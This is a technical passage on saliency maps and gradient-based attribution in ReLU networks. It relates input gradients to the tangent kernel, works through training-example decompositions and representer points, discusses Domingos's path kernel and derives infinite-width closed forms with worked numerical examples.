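The kernel between $x$ and $z=(1,2)$ stays at 12, because the third unit is off at $z$, but the cosine similarity of the weight gradients at $x$ and $z$ rises from 0.52 to 0.63. Rescaling a single unit can therefore change how similar two inputs are relative to other pairs, whereas multiplying the whole kernel by a constant would not.

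As a result, two networks with identical explanations can respond differently to the same training example. Suppose the kernel stayed fixed while each network trained on $x$ alone until its output there had risen by 1. The output at $z$ would rise by $12/36$, or one third, in the original network and by $12/24$, or one half, in the rescaled one.

The column identity still holds after the rescaling because the third entry of each column doubles while the third entry of its gradient halves. The kernel multiplies gradients by gradients, so no doubled entry offsets the halving.

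### Why the kernel is not enough

The weights affect the first-layer term only through the PTK, which is the same for every feature. Saliency depends on how the signal aligns with each column of $W_0$, including the signs.

A feature that the network ignores can still have a large kernel share. If the three-unit network has a third input feature whose weights are all zero, and this feature equals 3 in both $x$ and $z$, its attribution is zero. This satisfies an axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a zero score for any variable that the function doesn't depend on. But the feature's share of the first-layer term between $x$ and $z$ is $3\times3\times2=18$, while the two features that the network does use contribute 4 each. The share is large because a gradient step would change the weights leaving the unused feature, and training could make the network use the feature. A kernel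 share measures the effect of the next gradient step through a feature, so it is a poor substitute for an attribution, which also depends on the current weights that training has built up through such steps.

### Biases

With biases, the input's contributions no longer sum to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so gradient times input sums to its output, which yields the full-gradient decomposition:

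$$f(x) = \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) + \sum_{l=0}^{L} b_l\cdot\delta_l(x),$$

where $b_l$ is the list of biases in layer $l$. The second sum has the same form as the column identity, since the gradient of the output in $b_l$ is $\delta_l$. These are also the signals whose inner products give the kernel its bias terms.

Adding a bias of −0.5 to the third unit of the example makes it compute $\max(a-b-0.5,\,0)$, which lowers the output at $x=(2,1)$ from 3 to 2. The gradient is still $(3,-3)$, and gradient times input is still $(6,-3)$, which sums to 3. The output differs from this sum by −1, which is the bias multiplied by the unit's signal of 2.

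Integrated gradients from a zero baseline has no separate term for this −1. The third unit now switches on halfway from the origin to $x$, so the average gradient is $(2,-2)$ and the attributions are $(4,-2)$, which sum to 2 as completeness requires. Compared with gradient times input, the attribution to $a$ is 2 lower and the attribution to $b$ is 1 higher, so integrated gradients has spread the effect of the bias over the two features.

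Srinivas and Fleuret prove that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. Within one linear region, a network with $d$ inputs computes $w\cdot x+b$, which has $d+1$ parameters, while a saliency map has only $d$ scores. The map therefore can't both stay constant across the region and always contain enough information to recover the output. Bias-free networks avoid this problem because $b$ is zero.

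Their illustration of the cost is a function equal to $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. It jumps elsewhere, which no ReLU network can do, but

$$x_1+3x_2+2\max(x_1-1,0)-2\max(x_2-1,0)$$

agrees with it in both regions and has no jumps. At $(4,4)$ and at $(1.5,1.5)$ the gradient is $(3,1)$. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(10,6)$ at the first point and $(2.5,3.5)$ at the second, so the ranking of the features reverses even though the output is equally sensitive to them at both points. I would not call either ranking an error. The second input is close enough to the boundary that most of its line from the origin lies in the region where $x_2$ matters more.

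The share of a network's output that comes from its biases depends on its architecture. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases of more than 20 ImageNet classifiers to zero. Most of the modern classifiers stopped working, and all the networks that were sensitive to the change used batch normalisation. This step rescales and shifts activations using averages from the training data. Among the networks without it, only one lost more than 1% in performance. These results fit Srinivas and Fleuret's observation that the shifts hidden in batch normalisation are often much larger than the explicit biases.

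Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from VGG-16 with little effect on accuracy or the visual explanations, but Hesse and colleagues found a 97.8% difference between the two attribution methods when biases were present. These findings come from different comparisons. An accuracy test uses the image at full strength, while integrated gradients from zero also uses fainter and fainter copies of it, where even small biases can determine which gates are open.

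The decomposition also works from any hidden layer. The output equals the sum of each activation times its gradient, plus the contributions of the biases above that layer. In an ordinary ResNet-50, Grabska-Barwińska found that the activation-times-gradient sums differed greatly from the class score of 18.3 and were negative in many layers. After she gradually removed the biases and retrained the network, the sum exactly equaled the new class score of 20.2 in every layer. Signed attribution maps became more accurate, but maps of absolute values hardly improved, and the best explanations she could extract from the network were no better than before. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her evidence comes mainly from one network, but it suggests that an exact sum does not guarantee a good explanation.

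### Baselines other than zero

For a baseline $x'$, the column identity needs the average signal $\bar\delta_0$ along the line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j-x'_j)\; w_j\cdot\bar\delta_0 .$$

In the original three-unit network, without biases, the baseline for $x=(2,1)$ is now $z=(1,2)$. The third gate is off for the first half of the line from $z$ to $x$ and on for the second, so the average signal is $(1,-1,1)$ and the average gradient is $(2,-2)$. Multiplying this gradient elementwise by $x-z=(1,-1)$ gives the integrated gradients attribution, $(2,2)$. Its entries sum to 4, the difference between the outputs 3 at $x$ and −1 at $z$.

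Feature $b$ has an attribution of −3 with the zero baseline and +2 with the baseline $z$. Both are reasonable, because having some $b$ rather than none lowers the output, and having less $b$ than $z$ does raises it. The kernel value $\Theta(x,z)$ can't replace this calculation even when the weights are known, because it depends on the signals at $x$ and $z$ but not on those along the line between them.

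Another way to explain the same difference is to subtract gradient times input at $z$ from gradient times input at $x$, which gives $(6,-3)-(1,-2)=(5,-1)$. Integrating the gradient from $z$ to the origin and then to $x$, instead of along the straight line from $z$ to $x$, gives the same result. This attribution also sums to 4, so completeness is no reason to choose it over the straight-line one, or the reverse.

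Multiplying a single gradient by $x-x'$ is reliable only if the baseline lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the error is otherwise unbounded, because the gradient in another region may be completely different. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies first-order expansions of this kind layer by layer, with a reference point for each layer. In a small network, they found a substantial number of reference points outside the valid region. They also proved that the method reduces to a form of gradient times input if the reference points are locally constant, and that it can be used to justify any explanation if they may vary with the input.

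The zero baseline also depends on how the data are coded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a copy for values from −1 to 0, adjusting only the first-layer biases so that both networks made the same predictions. The gradients were identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero were not. Integrated gradients from a black image did match, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. When they instead added a checkerboard image to every input, it appeared in the integrated gradients attributions for every baseline they tried. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would have cancelled the effect, but that requires knowing what the preprocessing did.

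The kernel has the same weakness. If we subtract 1 from both features in the three-unit example and give the hidden units biases of 1, 1 and 0 to compensate, $x$ becomes $(1,0)$ and its gradient times input changes from $(6,-3)$ to $(3,0)$. The other input becomes $(0,1)$, so the inner product of the two inputs is zero and the weight part of the first-layer term falls from 8 to 0, while the PTK stays at 2.

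The average input is another common baseline. In the simulation by Koenen and Wright, one feature had a mean of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. When this feature has its average value, a perfectly fitted model gives it a score of 2 from a zero baseline and 0 from a baseline of feature means. The first score is the feature's total contribution, and the second is how far that contribution differs from the average. A zero baseline also tends to give low scores to features with values near zero, which Hesse and colleagues list among its limitations. This is a problem if zero carries meaning, as a dark region does in an X-ray.

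### Class probabilities and other activation functions

Classifiers usually turn their class scores $f_1,\dots,f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} .$$

A function $g(x)$ added to every score cancels out of this formula. The gradient of every score gains $\nabla g$, but the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that the saliency map of a class score can be changed arbitrarily without affecting any prediction. If $g$ has no trainable weights, the kernel of each score also stays the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies such a change to VGG-19, an image classifier. The change strongly distorted heatmaps based on the scores but did not affect those based on the probabilities.

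Explaining the probability instead has its own drawbacks. Doubling the input does not double a probability, so gradient times input no longer sums to the probability. Integrated gradients remains complete, but in a bias-free network with a zero baseline its attributions sum to $p_c-1/C$, because all scores are zero at the baseline and every class has probability $1/C$ there. Gradients of probabilities also shrink towards zero when the classifier is very confident.

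The difference between two class scores avoids both problems. It equals $\log(p_c/p_k)$, so any function added to all scores cancels. It is also the output of a ReLU network, so all the exact identities apply to it if the network has no biases. But an attribution of this difference explains only why the network scored one class higher than one particular alternative, and someone has to choose that alternative.

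As for other activation functions, the identities hold for any that consists of two straight pieces meeting at zero, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Hesse and colleagues note that max pooling and average pooling are harmless too. With a smooth activation $\sigma$, the column identity still holds but the attributions no longer sum to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret restore the sum by treating the gap between the activation and its slope times the pre-activation,

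$$\sigma(h)-\sigma'(h)\,h,$$

as an extra bias. For softplus, $\log(1+e^h)$, which is a smooth version of the ReLU, this bias is 0.69 at a pre-activation of 0 and only 0.04 at 5. Softplus units far from their switching point thus behave almost like ReLUs, and most of the discrepancy comes from units near it.

The attribution methods also no longer all agree. With tanh activations, a zero baseline and no biases, LRP and DeepLIFT still match each other but generally differ from gradient times input. With softplus or sigmoid activations, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions. They suspect the cause is the ratio $\sigma(h)/h$, which LRP uses in place of the slope. Neither function is zero at $h=0$, so the ratio becomes very large for small pre-activations and concentrates the attribution on a few features.

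## How training examples enter the saliency map

A kernel built from inner products of gradients doesn't include the first-layer weights, which are required to compute an attribution. But training updates those weights using the same gradients, so apart from their random starting values, they are a sum of contributions from the training examples. Substituting this sum into the formula for the input gradient expresses a saliency map as a weighted sum of training inputs.

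### What gradient descent does to the map

Let $x^{(i)}$ be the training inputs and $\ell_i'(t)$ the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output after $t$ steps. One step of gradient descent on the whole training set changes the first-layer weights to

$$W_0(t+1) = W_0(t) - \eta\sum_i \ell_i'(t)\;\delta_0(x^{(i)};t)\;x^{(i)\top}.$$

After $S$ steps, $W_0$ is its starting value plus all of these terms. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give this formula for any linear layer trained by gradient descent and trace the idea to work on the perceptron in the 1960s. They interpret the layer as a memory that stores every training input with its error signal. Given a new input, the layer retrieves each stored signal in proportion to the inner product between the new input and the corresponding stored input.

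The formula for $W_0$ is theirs, and the step from it to the saliency map is a derivation made here. Multiplying the trained matrix by the final signal at $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x f(x) = W_0(0)^\top\delta_0(x;S) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,x^{(i)},$$

$$c_i(x) = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{S-1}\ell_i'(t)\;\delta_0(x^{(i)};t)\cdot\delta_0(x;S).$$

Each training input enters the map with a single coefficient. This coefficient is the sum, over training steps $t$, of the input's loss derivative multiplied by an inner product of signals. The inner product resembles the PTK, but it takes the training input's signal from step $t$ and the signal at $x$ from the end of training. A training input has a positive coefficient if training mostly raised the network's output on it through units that raise the output at $x$ at the end of training.

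The earlier example used a gradient step on $z=(1,2)$ in the three-unit network $\max(a,0)-\max(b,0)+2\max(a-b,0)$, with a loss derivative of −1 and a learning rate of 0.01. If only the first layer trains, the PTK between $z$ and $x=(2,1)$ is 2, so the map at $x$ changes by $0.01\times2\times(1,2)$, from $(3,-3)$ to $(3.02,-2.96)$. The inner product of this change with $x$ is 0.08, which equals the rise in output predicted from the first-layer term.

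If both layers train, the map becomes $(3.0299,-2.9402)$. Of this, $(0.0199,0.0398)$ comes from the training input and $(3.01,-2.98)$ from the initial weights. The initial weights are constants, but their contribution also changes because it depends on the final signal $\delta_0(x;S)$, which training alters by changing the output weights.

If we freeze the first layer at its random values and train only the layers above, the sum over training inputs is empty and the initial part is the entire saliency map. Such a network may still classify well, so treating the initial part as pure noise and subtracting it would be wrong.

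If a pixel is zero in every training image, as the black corners of handwritten digits usually are, the weights leaving it never receive a gradient and keep their random initial values. The pixel's saliency is the inner product of these weights with the gradient backpropagated to the first hidden layer of the trained network, which is generally not zero. A corner can therefore appear bright on the saliency map without reflecting anything in the corners of the training images.

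Weight decay gradually removes the initial weights' contribution to the saliency map. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step before the usual update. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the initial values shrink to 0.7% of their size after 100,000 steps. Contributions from early training shrink in the same way, so the map increasingly consists of what the examples added recently.

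### Where training comes to rest

At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero. For the first layer this means

$$W_0 = \sum_i \beta_i\,\delta_0(x^{(i)})\,x^{(i)\top}, \qquad \beta_i = -\frac{\ell_i'}{\lambda}.$$

The initial weights have disappeared, and so has the history of training. This is the standard condition for a stationary point, which Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, use in a related form for any weight matrix. Multiplying by the signal at $x$, as before, gives a second identity derived here:

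$$\nabla_x f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,x^{(i)})\,x^{(i)}.$$

Both signals now belong to the same network, so the ordinary PTK appears. Examples that the network fits perfectly have $\beta_i=0$ and contribute nothing.

The same condition holds in every layer with the same coefficients $\beta_i$. In a bias-free ReLU network the output is also the inner product of the signal and the pre-activation at any layer, $f(x)=\delta_l(x)\cdot W_l x_l$. Substituting the stationary value of $W_l$ gives

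$$f(x)=\sum_i\beta_i\,\Theta_l(x,x^{(i)}) \quad\text{for every } l, \qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_i\beta_i\,\Theta(x,x^{(i)}).$$

Each layer term alone reproduces the output, so the terms' weighted sums over the training set must agree, but the terms themselves can differ for any particular pair of inputs.

Weight decay also removes some of the freedom to change the kernel without changing the function. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition for layer $l$ with $W_l$ gives $\lambda\|W_l\|^2=-\sum_i\ell_i'\,f(x^{(i)})$. The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all layers must have equal norms. Doubling one layer and halving the next would make their norms unequal, so the rescaled network would no longer be at a stationary point.

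A network with one hidden unit makes the identity concrete. Let $f(x)=v\max(w\cdot x,0)$ and train it on the single input $z=(0.6,0.8)$ with a target of 1, half the squared error and $\lambda=0.1$. At a stationary point,

$$0.1\,w=(1-f(z))\,v\,z, \qquad 0.1\,v=(1-f(z))\,(w\cdot z).$$

The first condition makes $w$ a multiple of $z$. Since $z$ has length 1, the two conditions together require $w\cdot z=v$ and $1-f(z)=0.1$, unless all weights are zero. The output at $z$ is therefore 0.9, slightly below the target because of the penalty, and $v^2=0.9$. The saliency map is

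$$v\,w = 0.9\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.54,0.72),$$

a scaled copy of the training input. In terms of the identity, $\beta=0.1/0.1=1$ and the PTK is $v^2=0.9$. The first-layer and last-layer terms are both 0.9, each equal to the output.

The map is the same wherever the unit is active. At $(1,0)$ the second feature is zero, but the map still gives it the higher score because it was larger in the only training example. Gradient times input gives $(0.54,0)$ instead.

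### One table of examples and features

Multiplying entry $j$ of the stationary saliency map by $x_j$ gives

$$x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)=\sum_i\beta_i\;x_j\,x^{(i)}_j\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,x^{(i)}).$$

Each term on the right is the feature's share of the first-layer kernel term, multiplied by the example's coefficient. A share alone is a poor attribution, but at a stationary point the weights are a sum over training examples, so adding the shares multiplied by these coefficients gives the feature's attribution exactly. If the terms are arranged in a table with one row per training example and one column per feature, each column sums to that feature's gradient times input, each row sums to that example's contribution to the output, and the whole table sums to the output.

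Take the one-unit network again, now with two training inputs, $(2,1)$ with a target of 6.2 and $(1,2)$ with a target of 2.9, and set $\lambda=0.3$. Training can come to rest at $w=(\sqrt3,0)$ and $v=\sqrt3$, where the outputs are 6 and 3. The first is 0.2 too low and the second 0.1 too high, so the coefficients are $2/3$ and $-1/3$. The PTK is 3 for every pair of active inputs. The saliency map is then $2\,(2,1)-1\,(1,2)=(3,0)$, and the table for the input $(2,1)$ is:

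| Training example | Feature $a$ | Feature $b$ | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An ordinary attribution correctly shows that feature $b$ has no effect. The table also shows that one example raises the score for $b$ by 2 and the other lowers it by 2.

As in kernel regression, a row does not give the effect of deleting its example. Dropping the −4 from $(1,2)$ would change the output at $(2,1)$ to 10, but removing $(1,2)$ and retraining changes the output to 6.07 and the saliency map to $(2.43,1.21)$.

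For integrated gradients with a baseline $x'$, we replace $x_j$ by $x_j-x'_j$ and average the PTK along the line from baseline to input. The grand total then becomes $f(x)-f(x')$. A classifier needs one coefficient per example and class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this coefficient is $(1-p_c)/\lambda$ for the correct class and $-p_c/\lambda$ for any other, where $p_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$ on that example. Every training image can therefore raise or lower the map of every class.

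### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues published the last-layer version of this expansion in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They penalise only the last layer and require only that its weights be at a stationary point. The score of a test input is then a sum over training examples, where each term is a coefficient times the inner product of the test and training inputs' last hidden activations. In the notation above, this sum is $\sum_i\beta_i\Theta_L(x,x^{(i)})$. Their coefficient has $2\lambda n$ in place of $\lambda$ because they average the loss over $n$ examples and omit the factor of one half from the penalty.

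Restricting the method to one layer makes it practical. For a trained network, Yeh and colleagues keep the lower layers and refit only the last one to match the original predictions. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they found a correlation of almost 1 between the original class probabilities and those rebuilt from the sum. Refitting took about 7 seconds, and each explanation took 0.1 seconds. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight, took 267 seconds per explanation.

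In their most informative case, a classifier of animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative contributors for all 12. These images contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, which a saliency map of the test image alone could not have shown.

Yeh and colleagues also take the gradient of their sum with respect to the test input, which splits the saliency map by training example. This is the closest published work to the table above. They show the split for one image of a zebra and one of a moose, using maps averaged over noisy copies of each image. Training photographs with a clearer view of the animal produced maps that focused more on the animal. Two images judged by eye are weak evidence that such splits are useful.

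The split also depends on the layer. In the two-example network, the last-layer version divides the map $(3,0)$ into $(4,0)$ from the first example and $(-1,0)$ from the second, while the first-layer version divides it into $(4,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Both use the same coefficients and sum to the same map, but only the first-layer version shows the contributions to feature $b$ cancelling. This is because the last-layer version passes every contribution back through the trained weights $w$, whose $b$ component is already zero, while the first-layer version expands those weights in terms of the training inputs. Neither version gives an example's true share, so an explanation has to state which layer it uses.

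*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, says that representer points have the drawback of using only the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model. The first-layer expansion avoids this drawback but has the demanding requirement that the first layer be stationary as well.

### Domingos's path kernel

Pedro Domingos made a much broader claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine has the form of kernel regression plus a constant. According to Domingos, it "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and deep networks do approximately the same. His path kernel adds up the NTK over training,

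$$K_{\text{path}}(x,z)=\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,z)\,dt .$$

With infinitely small steps, integrating the training equation gives

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T\ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x^{(i)})\,dt .$$

Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel to get $f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i(x)\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x^{(i)})$, where $a_i(x)$ is an average of $-\ell_i'$ weighted by the NTK.

These coefficients depend on $x$, which the definition of a kernel machine does not allow. With such coefficients, almost any function can be written in this form by multiplying and dividing. Domingos acknowledges the dependence in his slides *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) call the dependence difficult to interpret and conclude that only the network's rate of change during training is exactly a kernel machine. For steps of finite size, they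 prove a version of the formula with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. Their proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.

Domingos's claim suggests that networks interpolate near their training data and extrapolate badly. Courtois and colleagues found examples for and against this. An image network that learned to fill in outlined shapes was almost perfect on familiar shapes and failed on very different ones. They also designed a small convolutional network for a one-dimensional version of the task. Trained on sequences with 10 marks, it had an error of $10^{-7}$ on sequences with 20, provided its layers were wide enough. Slightly enlarging one filter stopped the network from converging. Having a path-kernel expansion does not determine whether a network will extrapolate well.

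In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) correct the formula for finite steps. They hold the training gradients fixed during each step and average the gradient at the test input along the straight line between the old and new weights. To get a single kernel machine, they also need an untrained network with constant output and loss derivatives that never change. They meet the first requirement by initializing the last layer to zero. For the second, they treat the log-softmax as part of the network, so the cross-entropy loss is the negative of one output and its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. The errors, which shrink during training, then appear in the kernel instead of the coefficients.

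In tests on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, a single evaluation per step, as in earlier path kernels, matched the outputs poorly, and the tests used up to 200. Most contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, which makes it harder to read the kernel as a list of similar examples.

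The trajectory identity for saliency needs no such averaging, because the input gradient is linear in $W_0$ and only the final signal at $x$ matters. But its coefficients pair signals from different moments in training, so they don't form a symmetric kernel either. These problems disappear at a stationary point, where the coefficients $\beta_i$ don't depend on $x$, there is no initial term, and every layer term is a proper kernel. A bias-free ReLU network at such a point is exactly a kernel machine. Even so, "memorizes" is misleading, because the similarity function comes from the trained weights and so contains whatever the network has learned.

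### Convergence, optimisers, biases and gates

Training usually stops before the gradient is exactly zero. If $G$ is the remaining gradient with respect to $W_0$, including the penalty, then $W_0$ equals the sum over examples plus $G/\lambda$, and the saliency map contains an extra term, $G^\top\delta_0(x)/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.0001$, dividing by $\lambda$ multiplies the remaining gradient by 10,000. Yeh and colleagues warn that their method needs a very precise stationary point, and they refine the last layer with a more exact optimiser after ordinary training. Refining all layers of a large network is much harder. The stationary identity isn't available without weight decay.

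The trajectory identity holds even if training hasn't converged, but it requires the signals from every training step. Irie and colleagues note that the number of stored inputs is the batch size times the number of steps. *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, a short research note, proposes saving the weights at a few stages of training and using the NTK at each to rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. The same snapshots could be used to approximate the coefficients $c_i(x)$.

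With random batches, each step's sum includes only the examples in the batch. Momentum, which reuses past gradients, changes the coefficients but still adds multiples of training inputs. Adam, however, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so an example's contribution to the map is its input with each pixel multiplied by a different factor. The stationary identity doesn't depend on the optimiser, as long as the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the weights it converges to generally don't satisfy the identity.

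Both saliency identities still hold when the network has biases, because the input gradient is still $W_0^\top\delta_0$. But gradient times input no longer sums to the output. If weight decay also applies to the biases, each bias is also a sum over training examples, $b_l=\sum_i\beta_i\,\delta_l(x^{(i)})$, and the table needs one more column, whose entry for example $i$ is $\beta_i\sum_l\mathcal{K}_l(x,x^{(i)})$. If the biases are exempt from weight decay, as they often are in practice, their contribution to the output doesn't split across examples in this way.

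In a convolutional network, the first layer stores patches of the training images, and the saliency map combines these patches. A patch from anywhere in a training image can contribute at any position in the map, weighted by the inner product of the signals at the two positions.

Finally, a ReLU network can come to rest exactly where a gate switches. Suppose we train the one-unit network with $\lambda=0.1$ on $(1,0)$ with a target of 1 and on $(0.6,0.8)$ with a target of −1. With a positive output weight, the unit can't produce a negative output, so its best output for the second example is zero. At one resting point, the pre-activation on that example is exactly zero, and the network's saliency map for active inputs is $(0.875,-0.656)$. Under the usual convention that the derivative at zero is zero, the second example contributes nothing to the identity, which then gives $(1.37,0)$. The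 identity gives the correct map only if we set that derivative to 0.075, a value that standard backpropagation never uses.

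## Saliency in the infinite-width limit

The pre-activation tangent kernel (PTK) of a finite network depends on its weights, but in an infinitely wide network with random weights it depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The expected similarity of the inputs' saliency maps depends on this angle in nearly the same way. The trained network's saliency also has an explicit formula in this limit, which shows that the saliency map is discontinuous at training inputs.

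### The kernel in closed form

Take one hidden layer of $m$ units and draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{r=1}^{m} v_r \max(w_r\cdot x,\,0).$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the closed gates, which are half of all gates on average. Let $x$ and $z$ be unit vectors with angle $\theta$ between them, and let $u=\cos\theta$.

The PTK is $2/m$ times the sum of $v_r^2$ over the units that are on at both inputs. As $m$ grows, it settles at twice the probability that a random unit is on at both. A unit is on when its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of the input. In the plane of $x$ and $z$, the directions within 90 degrees of both fill a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$ out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so the probability is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, the value that RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, gives in its tutorial on the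 NTK. The PTK therefore tends to

$$k_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi},$$

and the inner product of the hidden activations tends to

$$k_1(u)=\frac{u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

The layer formula then gives the whole kernel, as Bietti and Mairal write it in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*:

$$\Theta(x,z)=k_1(u)+u\,k_0(u).$$

For inputs of other lengths, the right-hand side is multiplied by the product of their lengths. For unit-length inputs 60 degrees apart, $u=0.5$, $k_0=0.67$ and $k_1=0.61$. The first-layer term is $0.5\times0.67=0.33$, so the kernel is $0.33+0.61=0.94$, compared with 2 for identical inputs.

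### Saliency similarity in a random network

The input gradient adds up $v_r w_r$ over the units that are on, with the same factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front. In the inner product of two input gradients, products of different units average to zero because their output weights have independent signs. A unit paired with itself contributes $v_r^2\,\|w_r\|^2$ if it is on at both inputs. With $d$ input features, the squared length of $w_r$ averages $d$ whatever its direction, so

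$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\nabla_x f(z)\bigr]=d\,k_0(u).$$

The expected similarity of two inputs' saliency maps is exactly $d\,k_0(u)$ at any width, where $u$ is the inner product of the inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel's first-layer term is $u\,k_0(u)$, which is this similarity multiplied by $u$ and divided by $d$. For perpendicular inputs, the first-layer term is zero, but the expected correlation of the saliency maps is one half.

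This result holds only in expectation, even for very wide networks. The PTK is an average over $m$ units, so it approaches its mean as $m$ grows. The inner product of two input gradients also includes cross terms between different units, which come from the off-diagonal entries of $W_0W_0^\top$. Each cross term has mean zero, but there are about $m^2$ of them, and their sum stays the same size however wide the layer is.

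A larger number of input features does help. In the limit, the saliency map of one input is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Its squared length has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With two features, the standard deviation is as large as the mean, but with the 784 pixels of a small digit image, it is only 5% of the mean. For two such images 60 degrees apart, the cosine similarity of their maps would be 0.67, give or take about 0.02.

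The saliency map of an untrained network with random weights is pure noise, but the maps for two inputs share much of that noise because the same gates are open. Similar saliency maps are therefore weak evidence that a trained network has found something common to two images.

### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, each layer turns the cosine of its inputs into a new cosine for the next one, $u_{l+1}=k_1(u_l)$, starting from $u_0=u$. Each layer of gates multiplies the correlation of the backpropagated signals by $k_0$ of the cosine at that layer. For $L$ hidden layers, the PTK at the first layer and the whole kernel become

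$$\mathcal{K}_0=\prod_{l=0}^{L-1}k_0(u_l),\qquad \Theta=\sum_{l=0}^{L}u_l\prod_{j=l}^{L-1}k_0(u_j).$$

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) gives an equivalent recursion for the kernel. The expected correlation of two saliency maps again equals the PTK, apart from a correction that shrinks as $1/d$. For two hidden layers and inputs 60 degrees apart, the correction is $0.06/d$, which is negligible for images.

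The table is for two inputs 60 degrees apart. Its last column gives the kernel divided by $L+1$, the kernel's value for identical inputs.

| Hidden layers | Cosine entering the last hidden layer | Expected saliency correlation | First-layer term | Kernel | Kernel as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
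| 10 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 4.11 | 0.37 |

As depth increases, the activations for two inputs become more alike, but their saliency maps become less alike. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) also finds that the correlation of the activations tends to 1. Each layer makes the saliency maps less similar because some of its gates are open for only one of the two inputs, and these reductions in similarity multiply across layers.

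Bietti and Bach's expansions of the two functions near $u=1$ give the speed of the drift. For small $t$,

$$k_1(1-t)\approx 1-t+0.30\,t^{3/2},\qquad k_0(1-t)\approx 1-0.45\,\sqrt{t}.$$

The first expansion implies that the angle between the activations at layer $l$ shrinks like $3\pi/l$. The second implies that layer $l$ multiplies the correlation of the signals by about $1-3/l$, and the product of these factors over $L$ layers falls like $1/L^3$. In very deep networks, doubling the depth therefore divides the saliency correlation by eight. The kernel levels off at a quarter of its maximum, because the later layers' terms pass through few gates. Two inputs can therefore have quite a large kernel value and almost unrelated saliency maps.

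### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) derives a much faster decay. In its theorem, the gradients at two inputs have correlation $1/2^L$ for a unit separated from the output by $L$ layers. At ten layers that is about 0.001, while the closed form above gives 0.08.

The difference arises because Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in every layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if independent coin flips had set the gates. Under this assumption, every layer halves the correlation. In the closed form, the share of units that are on for both inputs is $k_0/2$. For inputs 60 degrees apart, it is 33% in the first hidden layer, 37% in the third and 42% in the tenth. Even perpendicular inputs meet the assumption only in the first layer. ReLU activations are never negative, so the first-layer activations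 of perpendicular inputs have a positive cosine, 0.32, and 30% of the units in the second layer are on for both.

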